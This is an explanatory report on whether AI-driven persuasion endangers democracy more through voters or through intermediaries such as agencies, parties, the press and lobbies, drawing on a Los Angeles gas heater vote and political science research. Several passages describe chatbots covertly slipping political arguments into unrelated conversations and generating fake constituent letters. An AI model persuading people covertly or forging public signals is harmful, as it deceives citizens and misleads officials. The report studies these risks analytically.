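# Does AI persuasion threaten democracy through voters or through parties, the press, agencies and interest groups?

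## The claim and the terms it uses

In a representative democracy, citizens elect people to govern but decide few policies themselves. Party officials, journalists, agency staff, legislators' aides and lobbyists work between citizens and government, and act on some of the opinions they gather. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on AI in political representation, describes such go-betweens as institutions that "collect, interpret, and aggregate preferences". Communication technology has changed their work several times, from the printing press to digital platforms. The latest change comes from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write political messages in bulk and argue with one person at a time.

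Most public worry about AI persuasion is that a company, a party or a foreign government might use it to change millions of voters' minds before an election. Some researchers think this worry is misdirected. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, expects AI to have little effect on election results in the near future and is more troubled by careless use of it in governments, parties and newsrooms, because citizens may stop trusting them. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *We're getting the social media crisis wrong*, sees the harm more in degraded publics than in disinformation. A stronger claim is that AI manipulation endangers democracy less when it targets voters directly than when it deceives or steers the organizations between citizens and political decisions, such as parties, the press, agencies and interest groups.

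### One policy, from opinion to decision

A vote on a proposed gas heater fee shows what those bodies do. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for some 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against a staff proposal to cut smog. The proposal would have required manufacturers to make zero-emission models 30 percent of their heater sales in 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, and to pay a surcharge on gas heaters sold beyond the targets, according to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025).

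The board of South Coast AQMD saw public opinion in a form that the agency's staff had already reshaped. Staff originally planned a mandate to phase out gas heaters (CalMatters, 2025). After complaints about cost and consumer choice, the agency announced a revised version that still let homeowners choose gas. To write that version, staff had to judge which complaints many people shared and which concessions would meet them.

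Interest groups chose which citizens the board would hear from. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the utility SoCalGas and its allies urged mayors and other officials to send letters, testify and pass local resolutions against the rules, and that a consultant's campaign added more than 20,000 emails whose authenticity is still disputed. Environmental groups and a sheet metal workers' union brought their own speakers to support the rules.

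News outlets told the public what was being decided. The Los Angeles Times (2025) said at the top of its story that the surcharges would have made gas heaters more expensive, while CalMatters called the package the agency's boldest smog-fighting proposal in years. Both descriptions are accurate, but they draw a reader's attention to different considerations.

Elected officials then interpreted what had reached them. The board's members included mayors, council members and county supervisors, and one who voted no said that some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town". Ten days later the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025) presented the result as a popular victory and said that more than 250 people had spoken against the measure. Legal Planet, a blog whose writers favoured the rules, gave a different picture of the public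 at the same hearing. It described a similar number of speakers for and against combined, with a "huge showing" of supporters among them. The board also faced pressure from the US attorney in Los Angeles, who had warned it to expect a legal challenge.

If the same fee came before a state legislature, party leaders would decide whether to campaign on it, whether to trade it away for something else and what to tell their supporters. Many citizens have no settled view on heaters and would adopt the view of a politician or commentator they trust. Political scientists call the signal these citizens follow an elite cue. Citizens and the bodies that speak for them therefore influence each other.

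### The terms

An intermediary is an organisation or office that stands between citizens and decisions and selects, sums up or acts on what citizens want. Parties, news outlets, agencies, legislators' offices and interest groups are all intermediaries in this sense. Some scholars use the word more narrowly. Shah and Runey's *What is democratic resilience?* (2025) recommends a framework whose "intermediary level" contains only parties and the party system. The wider meaning suits the heater case, in which an agency, a utility and several newsrooms did the selecting. Selection is not in itself manipulation. The board received 30,000 written comments on the proposal, according to CalMatters, and could not have acted on them unless somebody condensed them.

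Mass persuasion means changing the views or votes of many citizens directly. A false signal is a message, comment, poll answer or news item that misleads an intermediary about what the public wants or about what is true. It can mislead about one and be accurate about the other. A resident who writes to the board sincerely believing that the fee is a ban tells it correctly what she wants but misinforms it about the rule. A letter sent in her name without her knowledge misleads the board about her wishes, even if every fact in it is right. Astroturfing, which is much older than AI, is the practice of disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion.

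Capture is the state in which an intermediary regularly serves whoever influences it instead of the public it is meant to represent, inform or protect. The term comes from the study of regulators. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, through that industry's own intent and action. One 7–5 vote does not meet this definition, however strong the lobbying. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss complain that observers diagnose capture far too readily and treat a plausible story as proof. The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests looking to the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. By that standard,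 the question about the heater vote would be whether the board repeatedly falls short of federal clean-air law because the gas industry pushes it to.

Democratic resilience is the capacity of a democracy to keep fair elections, accountable government and policy that answers to citizens when someone tries to undermine them. Merkel (2023), in *What is Democratic Resilience and How Can We Strengthen It?*, similarly describes it as a capacity to "absorb external challenges and internal stressors" and to adapt without abandoning democracy's defining principles. He finds it at four levels: the constitutional powers, the parties, civil society and the political community. Damage at one level can spread quickly to the others, which gives some reason to look beyond voters. The concept is loosely defined. Shah and Runey cite a review of 748 academic publications in which fewer than 8 percent elaborated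 the term meaningfully, and they warn that a democracy that merely bounces back may restore its old injustices. For example, an agency already captured by an interest group could recover from an AI-driven campaign and still make policy that does not answer to citizens.

### Three routes for manipulation

AI can be used against this system at three points, the most familiar of which is the voter. A chatbot may use overt persuasion, trying to change her mind in a conversation openly meant for that, or stealth persuasion, slipping arguments into conversations about other things. A stealth campaign against the heater fee might include arguments against it in answers about energy bills. The campaign would change policy only if enough of the people it convinced went on to vote, complain or donate differently.

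A manipulator can also send false signals to the people who interpret public opinion, without changing what citizens think. They can write to a board member as invented constituents, use bots to fill in an opinion poll, or send a reporter a fabricated document. This requires fooling only a few dozen people about what millions think.

The remaining route is to influence the intermediary's own judgement. An aide might ask an AI system to summarise thousands of comments and get a summary that plays down the health arguments. The official who reads it is left with a distorted picture, even though nobody forged a comment. This route also includes more traditional influence. Schneier on Security's *AI and Political Lobbying* describes a system that would single out key legislators and search for the weakest points in the policymaking process instead of flooding inboxes. One of the 272 experts polled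 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commented that the people inside any organisation may be open to influence at scale, which could in turn influence the organisation. This was not a finding of the panel.

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) classifies harms by whether they affect citizens' ability to make informed choices, democratic mechanisms, or democracy's underlying principles. This report sorts them by target instead, so that it can ask which target matters most. A single campaign may use both routes, for example by misleading residents about a fee and then helping them write to the board.

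### The argument

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. Policy depends more on what intermediaries do than on what individual citizens believe.
2. In practice, AI changes the views or votes of few citizens.
3. AI can mislead or steer intermediaries cheaply.
4. Therefore the greater danger, and the better place for defence, lie with intermediaries.

Premise 1 has little to do with AI. Political scientists test it by comparing large numbers of policy decisions with the preferences of ordinary citizens, organised groups and parties. Testing premise 2 requires experiments on voters and records of real elections. The evidence on premise 3 is more scattered. It consists of experiments on legislators, cases of agencies that received large numbers of suspect comments, and records of how newsrooms, legislatures and parties use AI.

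Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if intermediaries also fail to notice and correct the manipulation. For example, an official who gives form letters little weight is not misled much when 20,000 of them are fake. The claim about defence also needs its own evidence, because a danger can be greatest in one place but easier to reduce in another.

The studies behind the premises differ in what they can establish. A survey experiment assigns people at random to a message or conversation and then asks their views, so it measures how persuasive the message or conversation is once people are paying attention. A field experiment also assigns people at random, but in the setting where they normally act, so its results also depend on how often the message reaches them and whether they pay attention to it. A case report describes what happened in one place without a comparison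 group. It can show that something is possible, but not how common it is or what would have happened otherwise.

Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are, so that they can compare studies that used different scales. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran both kinds of experiment on one sample of 3,160 registered voters. Some used a chatbot for eight weeks that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had a single, openly persuasive conversation during the final survey. Opinion moved by 0.034 SD over the eight weeks and by 0.36 SD after the single conversation. One SD was about 1.4 points on the study's five-point scale, so the average answer shifted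 by about a twentieth of a point and half a point, respectively. When opinions were treated as votes on a $1,500 monthly payment, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The gap supports premise 2, because campaigns cannot assign voters to conversations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, report that people in the United States and Britain judged campaign outreach by AI less acceptable than the same outreach by a human. However, their respondents judged descriptions of encounters and may behave differently in real ones.

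### The rival view

Someone who fears mass persuasion can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. Voters choose who governs, and a new government can replace agency heads and rewrite the laws agencies work under. In a referendum, voters decide the policy itself. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* describes a fictional referendum in which AI-generated personas create an illusion of consensus, the mainstream parties and civil society groups go unheard, and the measure passes with 58 percent of the vote. Many places do hold referendums, and intermediaries give less protection in them.

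Small effects can also decide a close election. In a two-way race, each voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a net switch of 1 percent of voters changes the margin by two points, which is more than the margin in some elections. Velez and colleagues concede that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close contest, although their 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 and they had picked an issue on which opinions should move easily. Opinions of candidates may be no harder to change than opinions of policies. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Researchers arranged these conversations too, so the experiment doesn't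 show how many voters would ever have one.

Finally, the rival case holds that intermediaries follow voters. The board member with the angry constituents had reason to fear them, and a politician who misjudges the public can lose office. If officials mostly do what voters want, then whoever changes voters' minds also changes policy, and intermediaries only pass the change along. Supporters of the claim reply that officials never observe the electorate directly. Officials rely on letters, meetings, polls and news stories, all of which can mislead, so they follow their impression of public opinion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how accurate that impression is and how quickly an election or a well-run poll corrects it.

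## Studies of who shapes policy: voters, parties or organised groups

Premise 1, that policy depends more on what intermediaries do than on what individual citizens believe, could be true in two ways. Citizens could get their opinions from parties, politicians and the press, or organised groups could win decisions whatever citizens think. Political scientists have studied both possibilities for decades, mostly in the United States and mostly without considering AI.

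### Where citizens get their opinions

The usual starting point is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller noticed that many people give different answers to the same survey question a few months apart. He concluded that on most issues, most citizens have a mix of reasons to lean one way or the other, which he called considerations, rather than a finished opinion. They form an answer when asked.

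In Zaller's model, the more attention a person pays to politics, the more likely she is to receive a political message. She then accepts or rejects it. She rejects a message that clashes with her values or her party only if she knows enough to notice the clash, and an elite cue often alerts her to it. When a pollster later asks for her view, she averages whichever accepted considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. A resident who has just read about the price of a new heater may therefore answer a question about the Los Angeles surcharge differently than if she had just read an article on asthma.

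The chance that a message changes someone's mind is a product:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given that she received it)

Voters who pay more attention to politics are more likely to hear a message but less likely to accept it. Suppose, for illustration, that an inattentive voter has a 10 percent chance of hearing a message and a 90 percent chance of accepting it if she does. Her chance of changing her mind is 9 percent. A very attentive voter, with a 95 percent chance of hearing it and a 10 percent chance of accepting it, has about the same chance. A moderately attentive voter, at 50 and 60 percent, has a 30 percent chance, so moderately attentive voters are the most likely to change their minds.

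What leaders say also affects public opinion. Zaller found that in 1964, when most American leaders backed the Vietnam War, attentive citizens supported it most, whether they were liberal or conservative. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals and conservatives had split the same way. Zaller's model may also explain part of the gap that Velez and colleagues found between eight weeks of stealth persuasion and one open conversation, since they surveyed people after the open conversation while its arguments were still fresh.

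When a voter agrees with her candidate, it is hard to tell whether she chose him for his policies or adopted his policies because she supported him. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) tests this with panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once, by comparing their answers before and after an issue suddenly became prominent. Voters who choose by policy should move toward the opponent if they disagree with their candidate on the issue, while voters who follow should keep the candidate and change their opinion. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers put part of their public pension contributions into private accounts. Voters who learned where the candidates stood mostly kept their candidate and adopted his position. Lenz found much the same in his other cases. Voters did respond to performance, though, and turned against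 leaders when they thought the economy was doing badly.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels go further in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They reject what they call the folk theory of democracy, in which citizens hold policy preferences, elect candidates who share them and so steer the government. They argue that most people vote out of party loyalty and group identity, and that many of the rest reward or punish incumbents for events no government controls. In their best-known example, beach towns in New Jersey gave President Woodrow Wilson fewer votes in 1916 after a summer of shark attacks. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later checked shark attacks across many elections and found little evidence that they affect votes. The argument about loyalty and identity has much broader support, including from Lenz's panel data.

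On this evidence, someone trying to turn the public against a heater fee would do better to win over a trusted party leader than to argue with voters about heaters. Someone trying to defeat a candidate has less reason to go through leaders, because voters judge candidates' performance and character for themselves, though sometimes badly.

### Gilens and Page's 1,779 policy questions

Even if citizens borrow many of their opinions, those opinions could still decide policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 cases from a dataset that Gilens and his assistants had built from national poll questions asked between 1981 and 2002. Each question asked whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy, and the researchers checked whether that change happened within four years.

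For each case Gilens and Page had three measurements. The view of the average citizen was the estimated level of support at the 50th income percentile, and the view of "economic elites" was support at the 90th. For interest groups they took the organisations on *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies, added ten industries that spend heavily on lobbying, and recorded which side each had taken. Their index of net alignment was

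ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1)

where a group only somewhat in favour or opposed counted as half. The logarithm reflects an assumption that a second ally matters more than an eleventh. They then estimated a regression, a model that predicts the outcome from all three measurements at once and gives each a coefficient for its effect while the other two stay fixed. Bashir (2015) reprints the coefficients in a critique of the article:

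| Preferences of | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem influential on their own, but their coefficient falls almost to zero when the model also includes affluent citizens and interest groups. With those two groups neutral, a proposal had roughly a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens liked it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 percent as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and from 16 to 47 percent as interest groups went from strongly opposed to strongly favourable. Interest groups' net alignment had a correlation of only 0.04 with average citizens' preferences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

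Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used. Only the study's interest-group coefficient bears directly on premise 1. The affluent in the study are citizens who answered polls, so if policy follows their preferences and ignores those of middle-income citizens, it favours some citizens over others. That would be a serious failing, but it has nothing to do with intermediaries. The model does not measure what party leaders, newspapers or agencies wanted.

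### The replies

Bashir's main objection is that the preferences of middle-income and affluent people are too closely correlated for Gilens and Page's method to separate their influence reliably. The correlation is 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. The estimates therefore depend on the few cases where the groups differ, and chance can easily make the wrong group look influential. Bashir simulated data with the same correlations and set the true coefficient for the middle-income group at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. Gilens and Page's method still estimated it at essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. He also points out that their model explains less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

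In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien count cases instead of running a regression. They find that majorities of the middle and the affluent were on the same side in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases, or 89.6 percent. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the government adopted 37 percent of the policy changes that only the affluent favoured and 26 percent of those that only the middle favoured. The affluent's wins did not always move policy to the right; one was wider access to the abortion pill RU-486, which a majority of the middle opposed.

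Gilens responds to counts of this kind by distinguishing getting what you want from having influence. He and Page call it "democracy by coincidence" when ordinary citizens win only because the affluent happen to agree. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, had argued that this coincidence gives the middle much of what it wants, because the policies the middle likes most are usually also the ones the affluent like most. He added that even where support differs, policy ends up about where it would if officials served the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, disputed that this was enough. He also found that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this comparison used 5.1 percent of the data and amounted to about 20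 different outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

Gilens's conceptual point is the stronger one when the question is what a manipulator could achieve. If middle-income voters get their way only when the affluent agree, then changing middle-income voters' minds achieves nothing, however often policy matches their wishes. But his data can't show whether this is so. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, re-examines another method Gilens had used, which kept only policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns shows that this selection produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern holds within each part of a dataset but vanishes in the pooled data.

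Policies that are more popular with the affluent than with the poor tend to pass more often and, because of how they were selected, to have low support among the poor. The reverse is true of policies that are more popular with the poor. Within each set, policies with more support among the poor are more likely to be adopted, but this relationship nearly disappears when the sets are pooled, because the set with less support among the poor passes more often. Enns built 1,000 artificial datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence and ran Gilens's method on them. The coefficients were typically −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 from the real data.

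Enns concludes that these data cannot show which income group policy follows, not that the two groups have equal influence. When he simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, the corrected method still showed the poor as having influence, because the two groups' preferences are so similar. He adds that the data have no bearing on the power of billionaires, because the "affluent" are people at the 90th percentile, whose family income in 2022 was about $155,000, roughly that of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California.

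The data can, however, separate the public as a whole from interest groups, because their positions are almost unrelated. Premise 1 depends on this comparison. When Enns includes both in one model, they predict policy about equally well. Going from the lowest to the highest level of public support in the data multiplies the odds of adoption by about 19, and going from the least to the most favourable group alignment multiplies them by about 14. When Enns separates business groups from mass-membership groups such as unions, the coefficients are 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business and 1.11 for the membership groups. The gap between the public and business is within the margin of error.

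### What happens when opinion moves

Comparing many policies at once gives only indirect evidence about cause. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2017) instead follows the 50 American states from 1936 to 2014. It finds that state policy responds to changes in residents' opinions and has become more responsive over time. Direct democracy, such as ballot measures, and campaign finance rules seemed to make no difference to responsiveness. The response is slow. In a passage quoted by MIT News, Caughey and Warshaw attribute large shifts to "incremental responsiveness over many years".

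Caughey and Warshaw's *Dynamic Democracy* (2022) extends the work to 72 issue areas, where state policy matched majority opinion about 60 percent of the time. In this account, voters have some influence over politicians. Extreme candidates do modestly worse at the polls, and a party that narrowly wins a governorship tends to lose votes at the next election. Warshaw said on the Niskanen Center programme *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?* that officials also adjust between elections because they fear losing. By contrast, Steven Rogers's *Accountability in State Legislatures* finds that voters seldom reward or punish state legislators for what they do in office.

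Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, warns that a single liberal-to-conservative score measures how consistently people give liberal or conservative answers, not which policies they want. Someone with extreme views in both directions scores as a moderate. This problem applies more to Caughey and Warshaw's broad measure of a state's conservatism than to their issue-by-issue comparison.

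Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien find the public pushing back. In Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* the public behaves like a thermostat. Citizens have some preferred level of a policy, P\*, and what they tell a pollster is whether they want more or less than the current level, P. Their relative preference is

R = P\* − P

If people want 100 units of defence spending and the government provides 80, they ask for more. If it provides 110, they ask for less, although their preferences have not changed. Soroka and Wlezien find this pattern for military, health and welfare spending, according to the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left?*. Politicians who want re-election then adjust the budget. Most income groups send them similar signals. Enns and Wlezien find in *Who Gets Represented?* that income hardly affects preferences on matters such as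 crime. The exception is welfare, where rich and poor differ by more than 30 points and middle-income people side with the rich.

Public opinion that works like a thermostat would protect against captured intermediaries. If an industry steered an agency away from what people wanted, demand for the opposite policy would grow until a politician responded. But people can only react to changes they notice, and most learn about public spending from the news. The correction therefore depends on intermediaries too, and it is more plausible for the defence budget than for a surcharge on gas heaters.

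### Parties and the survival of democracy

A government can follow public opinion on spending and still dismantle the courts. Intermediaries, especially parties, have a larger role in research on how democracies survive than in research on who shapes policy.

Daniel Ziblatt's *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017) compares Britain and Germany as the vote spread to people without property. Britain's Conservatives built a strong national organisation with local branches, learned to win elections under the new rules and so had less reason to fear them. German conservatives built no comparable party and relied on outside pressure groups. In 1928 Alfred Hugenberg, who owned newspapers and a film company, took over the main conservative party, the German National People's Party, and later led it into an alliance with Hitler. Ziblatt argues that a weak party is easy for someone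 like Hugenberg to take over. This is close to what this report calls capture, though his evidence comes from a small number of countries.

Bartels reaches a related conclusion about present-day Europe in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023). Surveys over roughly two decades show little change in how Europeans feel about immigration, European integration or democracy, even as commentators described a populist wave. In Hungary and Poland, he argues, voters elected conservative parties for ordinary reasons, and party leaders then used their majorities to weaken courts and independent media.

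Voters did little to stop them, and Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik offer one explanation. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), they showed Americans pairs of invented candidates whose party and policies varied at random. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings made by judges from the other party. They estimated that only about 3.5 percent of voters would desert a candidate they otherwise preferred over such a position, and more polarised voters were less likely to do so. A real election showed a similar pattern. In 2017, a Republican running for Congress in Montana assaulted a reporter the day before the election, and for most voters party loyalty outweighed the assault.

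These studies suggest that voters rarely ask for an end to democracy and rarely punish a leader on their own side who attempts it. A good deal therefore depends on the people inside parties who choose and restrain leaders. Mass persuasion could also matter in a way that premise 1 overlooks. A campaign that made voters more hostile to the other party could make them less willing to punish such a leader, even if it changed nobody's vote or opinion of any policy.

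### Citizens as members of groups

The studies described so far all treat voters and intermediaries as separate things that researchers can measure and compare. Henry Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han object to this separation. They argue that people take part in politics as members of lasting groups and work out what they want by dealing with other members. On this view, people form many of their opinions within a union or church coalition, as well as expressing them through it.

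Their example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota. It brings together 46 Islamic centres and neighbourhood groups, some 500 child-care centres, churches, rural white working-class members and college students. It was part of the coalition behind a large package of social legislation that the state passed in 2023 with a one-vote majority in its Senate. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion. ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition, its Black barbershop group and some of its rural members supported the ruling. ISAIAH stayed together, which its former director, Doran Schrantz, credits to years of practice at bargaining over such differences, including a four-hour meeting of organisers every other Monday.

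This is one organisation, described largely by the person who ran it, and Farrell and Han say that most groups in American politics do not work this way. They also warn that strong groups can serve any cause, as when the dense network of associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. They worry that campaigns may use AI to assemble supporters through individually tailored messages, and that these supporters, with no ties to one another, would drift apart at the first disagreement. They offer this as a research question and have no data on it yet. If they are right, premise 1 poses a false choice, because anyone who damages a strong group also damages its members' ability to know and say what they want.

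### Separating voters from intermediaries

Premise 1 remains unproved as a general statement about American policy. In Enns's comparison, the best available, the preferences of the public and of interest groups predict policy about equally well, and in the states public opinion changes policy over the long run. The premise is better supported on where opinions come from and on whether leaders who undermine democracy face any check.

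These comparisons can also attribute influence to the wrong group. Suppose a party leader persuades her supporters to back a tax cut, polls record the new majority, and Congress passes the cut. In Enns's regression this counts as public influence, although the leader changed the public's opinion. Economists and political scientists have formal models of elites who shape opinion in this way, but a regression on poll results can't detect their influence. The comparisons can also overstate the influence of lobbies, since a lobby may endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass. They can understate the influence of voters, since a legislator who quietly drops a plan for fear of voters leaves no record of his reason. He may also be wrong about what voters want, since studies find that many legislators misjudge opinion in their own districts.

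Finally, the data come from questions that pollsters chose to ask. Gilens and Page note that narrow matters, such as a tax break for one or two firms, are rare in their sample, and suspect that groups have more influence there. The heater surcharge, which a regional board decided, could not have appeared in it. Premise 1 is most plausible for such decisions, which few voters follow and interest groups watch closely. On the large questions that decide elections, voters matter enough that someone able to change millions of minds could change policy. For those questions, the case for worrying mainly about intermediaries depends on premise 2, that AI in practice persuades few voters.

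## Theories of how manipulation could work through intermediaries

Premise 3 is that AI can mislead or steer intermediaries cheaply. Scholars have described several ways this could happen, some of them long before chatbots existed. A sender can give an office more material than it can handle, do the office's work for it, or fake messages from the public it is trying to hear. Party leaders and other elites can also use cheaper persuasion on voters. These accounts rest on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

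### Overload

Most US regulations go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider public comments on it. In the 1970s reformers opened such decisions to the public to break the hold of well-connected insiders. The law professor Wendy Wagner argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that unlimited openness gave the best-funded participants a new way to win. She uses the term information capture for gaining control of a rule by sending the agency far more information than is needed to make a point.

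A company may file as much material as it likes with an agency, whereas appeals courts limit the length of a brief. Over the years that a rule takes, the company sends studies, letters, follow-up memoranda and petitions for reconsideration, all of which agency staff have to read. Public interest groups on the other side also have to read them to respond. These groups drop out because they run out of money and struggle to explain a technical dispute to their donors. Agency staff then hear only from the company's side, which can also threaten to sue. Wagner claims only that this pressure "likely affects at least some of the choices" in the final rule.

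Older theories of capture depend on officials who are open to favours or want a job in the industry. Information capture works even on officials determined to resist it, and it can happen when nobody intends it. But it needs a technical subject that few voters follow, opponents with much less money, and a credible threat of litigation. Wagner based the theory mainly on federal pollution rules. The Los Angeles heater vote fits only partly, because the subject was technical but the rule's supporters did not drop out.

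AI could strengthen or weaken the mechanism Wagner describes. Dense technical comments used to require engineers and lawyers, and a language model can now draft them in minutes. But the groups she expects to drop out could weaken the mechanism by using the same models to read and answer those comments. Her theory would lose support if a comparison of many rules found that those with lopsided records favored the dominant sender no more than those with balanced records.

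According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, the public tends to see commenting on proposed rules as a vote, while regulators value comments only for technical information. Large numbers of simple letters should therefore matter less to an agency than to an office that treats its mail as a guide to public opinion, such as a legislator's.

### An office that can read 50 letters a day

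In a hypothetical example, a legislator's staff can read 50 letters a day and receive 40, all from real constituents. Thirty oppose a heater fee and 10 support it, so the staff correctly conclude that a quarter of the people who write are in favour. Then someone starts sending 2,000 generated letters a day, all in favour and signed with invented names. The staff have three simple ways to cope.

| Method | Genuine letters reaching staff | Generated letters reaching staff | Apparent support for the fee |
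|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything (before the flood) | 40 | 0 | 25% |
| Read 50 at random | about 1 | about 49 | about 99% |
| Count all letters by position | 40 | 2,000 | about 99% |
| Read only known senders | 10 | 0 | 60% |

A random sample of letters accurately reflects the mail but is useless for learning what constituents think. If 40 of a day's 2,040 letters are genuine and staff read 50, they can expect to see about one genuine letter a day, and on roughly 37 percent of days they will see none. Being able to recognise fakes doesn't solve this, because staff have to read the letters to do so, and reading one day's mail would take them 41 days. Counting letters is quicker if software sorts them, but whoever sends the most determines the result.

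Reading only letters from known senders keeps out every generated letter, however many are sent, but it also excludes 30 of the 40 real constituents. In the example, six of the 10 writers already on file support the fee, because people on file tend to be organised groups and regular correspondents. The staff therefore believe that a majority is in favour, although no generated letter has reached them. This method also does nothing against information capture, since the firms that Wagner describes are the senders an agency knows best.

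The example assumes that no constituent stands behind a generated letter, which won't always be true. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argue in AI Frontiers (2025) that an AI system that learned a citizen's views and spoke for her could make government more responsive. If 500 of the 2,000 letters came from residents using such assistants, a filter that removed machine-written text would silence more real people than the flood of letters did. The office needs to know whether a resident stands behind each letter, and it can no longer tell from the text.

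### Free labour for legislators

An intermediary can also be steered by help that it welcomes. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff started from the puzzle that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying worked by persuasion or by trading money for votes, lobbyists should concentrate on the undecided. The evidence for vote buying is also odd because the sums are so small. One careful study estimated that American farm groups had won votes on two farm bills by raising their contributions by $180 and $130.

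Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, propose that lobbying mostly consists of giving legislators free labour. In their model, a legislator cares about several issues, has to work to influence any of them, and never has enough staff time. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue gives her research, draft amendments and counts of likely votes. This help lets her do more without changing her opinions.

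Committed allies are the best targets for lobbyists because they put more of any time saved into the lobbyist's issue. Suppose a clean-air lobbyist saves a legislator's office 20 hours, for example by writing a speech the legislator was going to give anyway. If the office normally spends 30 of its 100 weekly hours on clean air and divides the saved time the same way, only 6 of the 20 hours go to clean air. An office that already spends 80 of its 100 hours on the issue would put in 16.

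Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying help is tied closely to the lobbyist's issue. An idea for an amendment, for example, is useful only if an aide works with the lobbyist to develop it. In effect the lobbyist matches each hour the office puts in, so an hour of staff time on clean air, say, produces more than an hour on anything else, and the legislator has a reason to move staff towards it. Other constituents' concerns may then get less attention, even though no legislator has taken a bribe or changed her mind. Hall and Deardorff conclude that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised".

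Lobbyists who help officials with shared goals have little reason to deceive them, so defences against false signals would not prevent this kind of influence. The help amounts to capture only if an office's priorities regularly follow it.

In *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* (2023), Sanders and Schneier were among the first to argue that AI threatened democracy more through lobbying than through voting. They expected it to give more power to those who were already powerful. One of their examples is microlegislation, small changes to a long bill that legislators hardly notice but that are worth a great deal to a client. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2023), they wrote that drafting and analysing these changes takes a well-paid team days or weeks, and that AI could do it "instantaneously and cheaply".

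Hall and Deardorff's model leads less directly to that conclusion. If research and drafting become nearly free for everyone, a legislator's own staff can produce them, and getting them from a lobbyist loses most of its value. A small charity can offer its allies the same analysis as an oil company. The legislator's own time, her standing with colleagues, and a lobbyist's private knowledge of who is wavering would remain scarce. Groups with good connections would keep their advantage, which could even grow, since groups would have only connections left to compete on. Sanders and Schneier later described a similar split in *Algorithms Are Coming for Democracy*. They expect AI to help local candidates who could not otherwise afford help, but to favour the richest campaigns nationally, because those have the most skilled people to use it.

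Hall and Deardorff also expect lobbying undecided legislators to be worthwhile only when the legislator has a weak preference, the matter will come to a public vote, and the outcome is in doubt. Most decisions in a legislature don't meet all three conditions. This casts doubt on a popular idea of the AI lobbyist, such as the system described on Schneier on Security, which would start with undecided members of the relevant committee.

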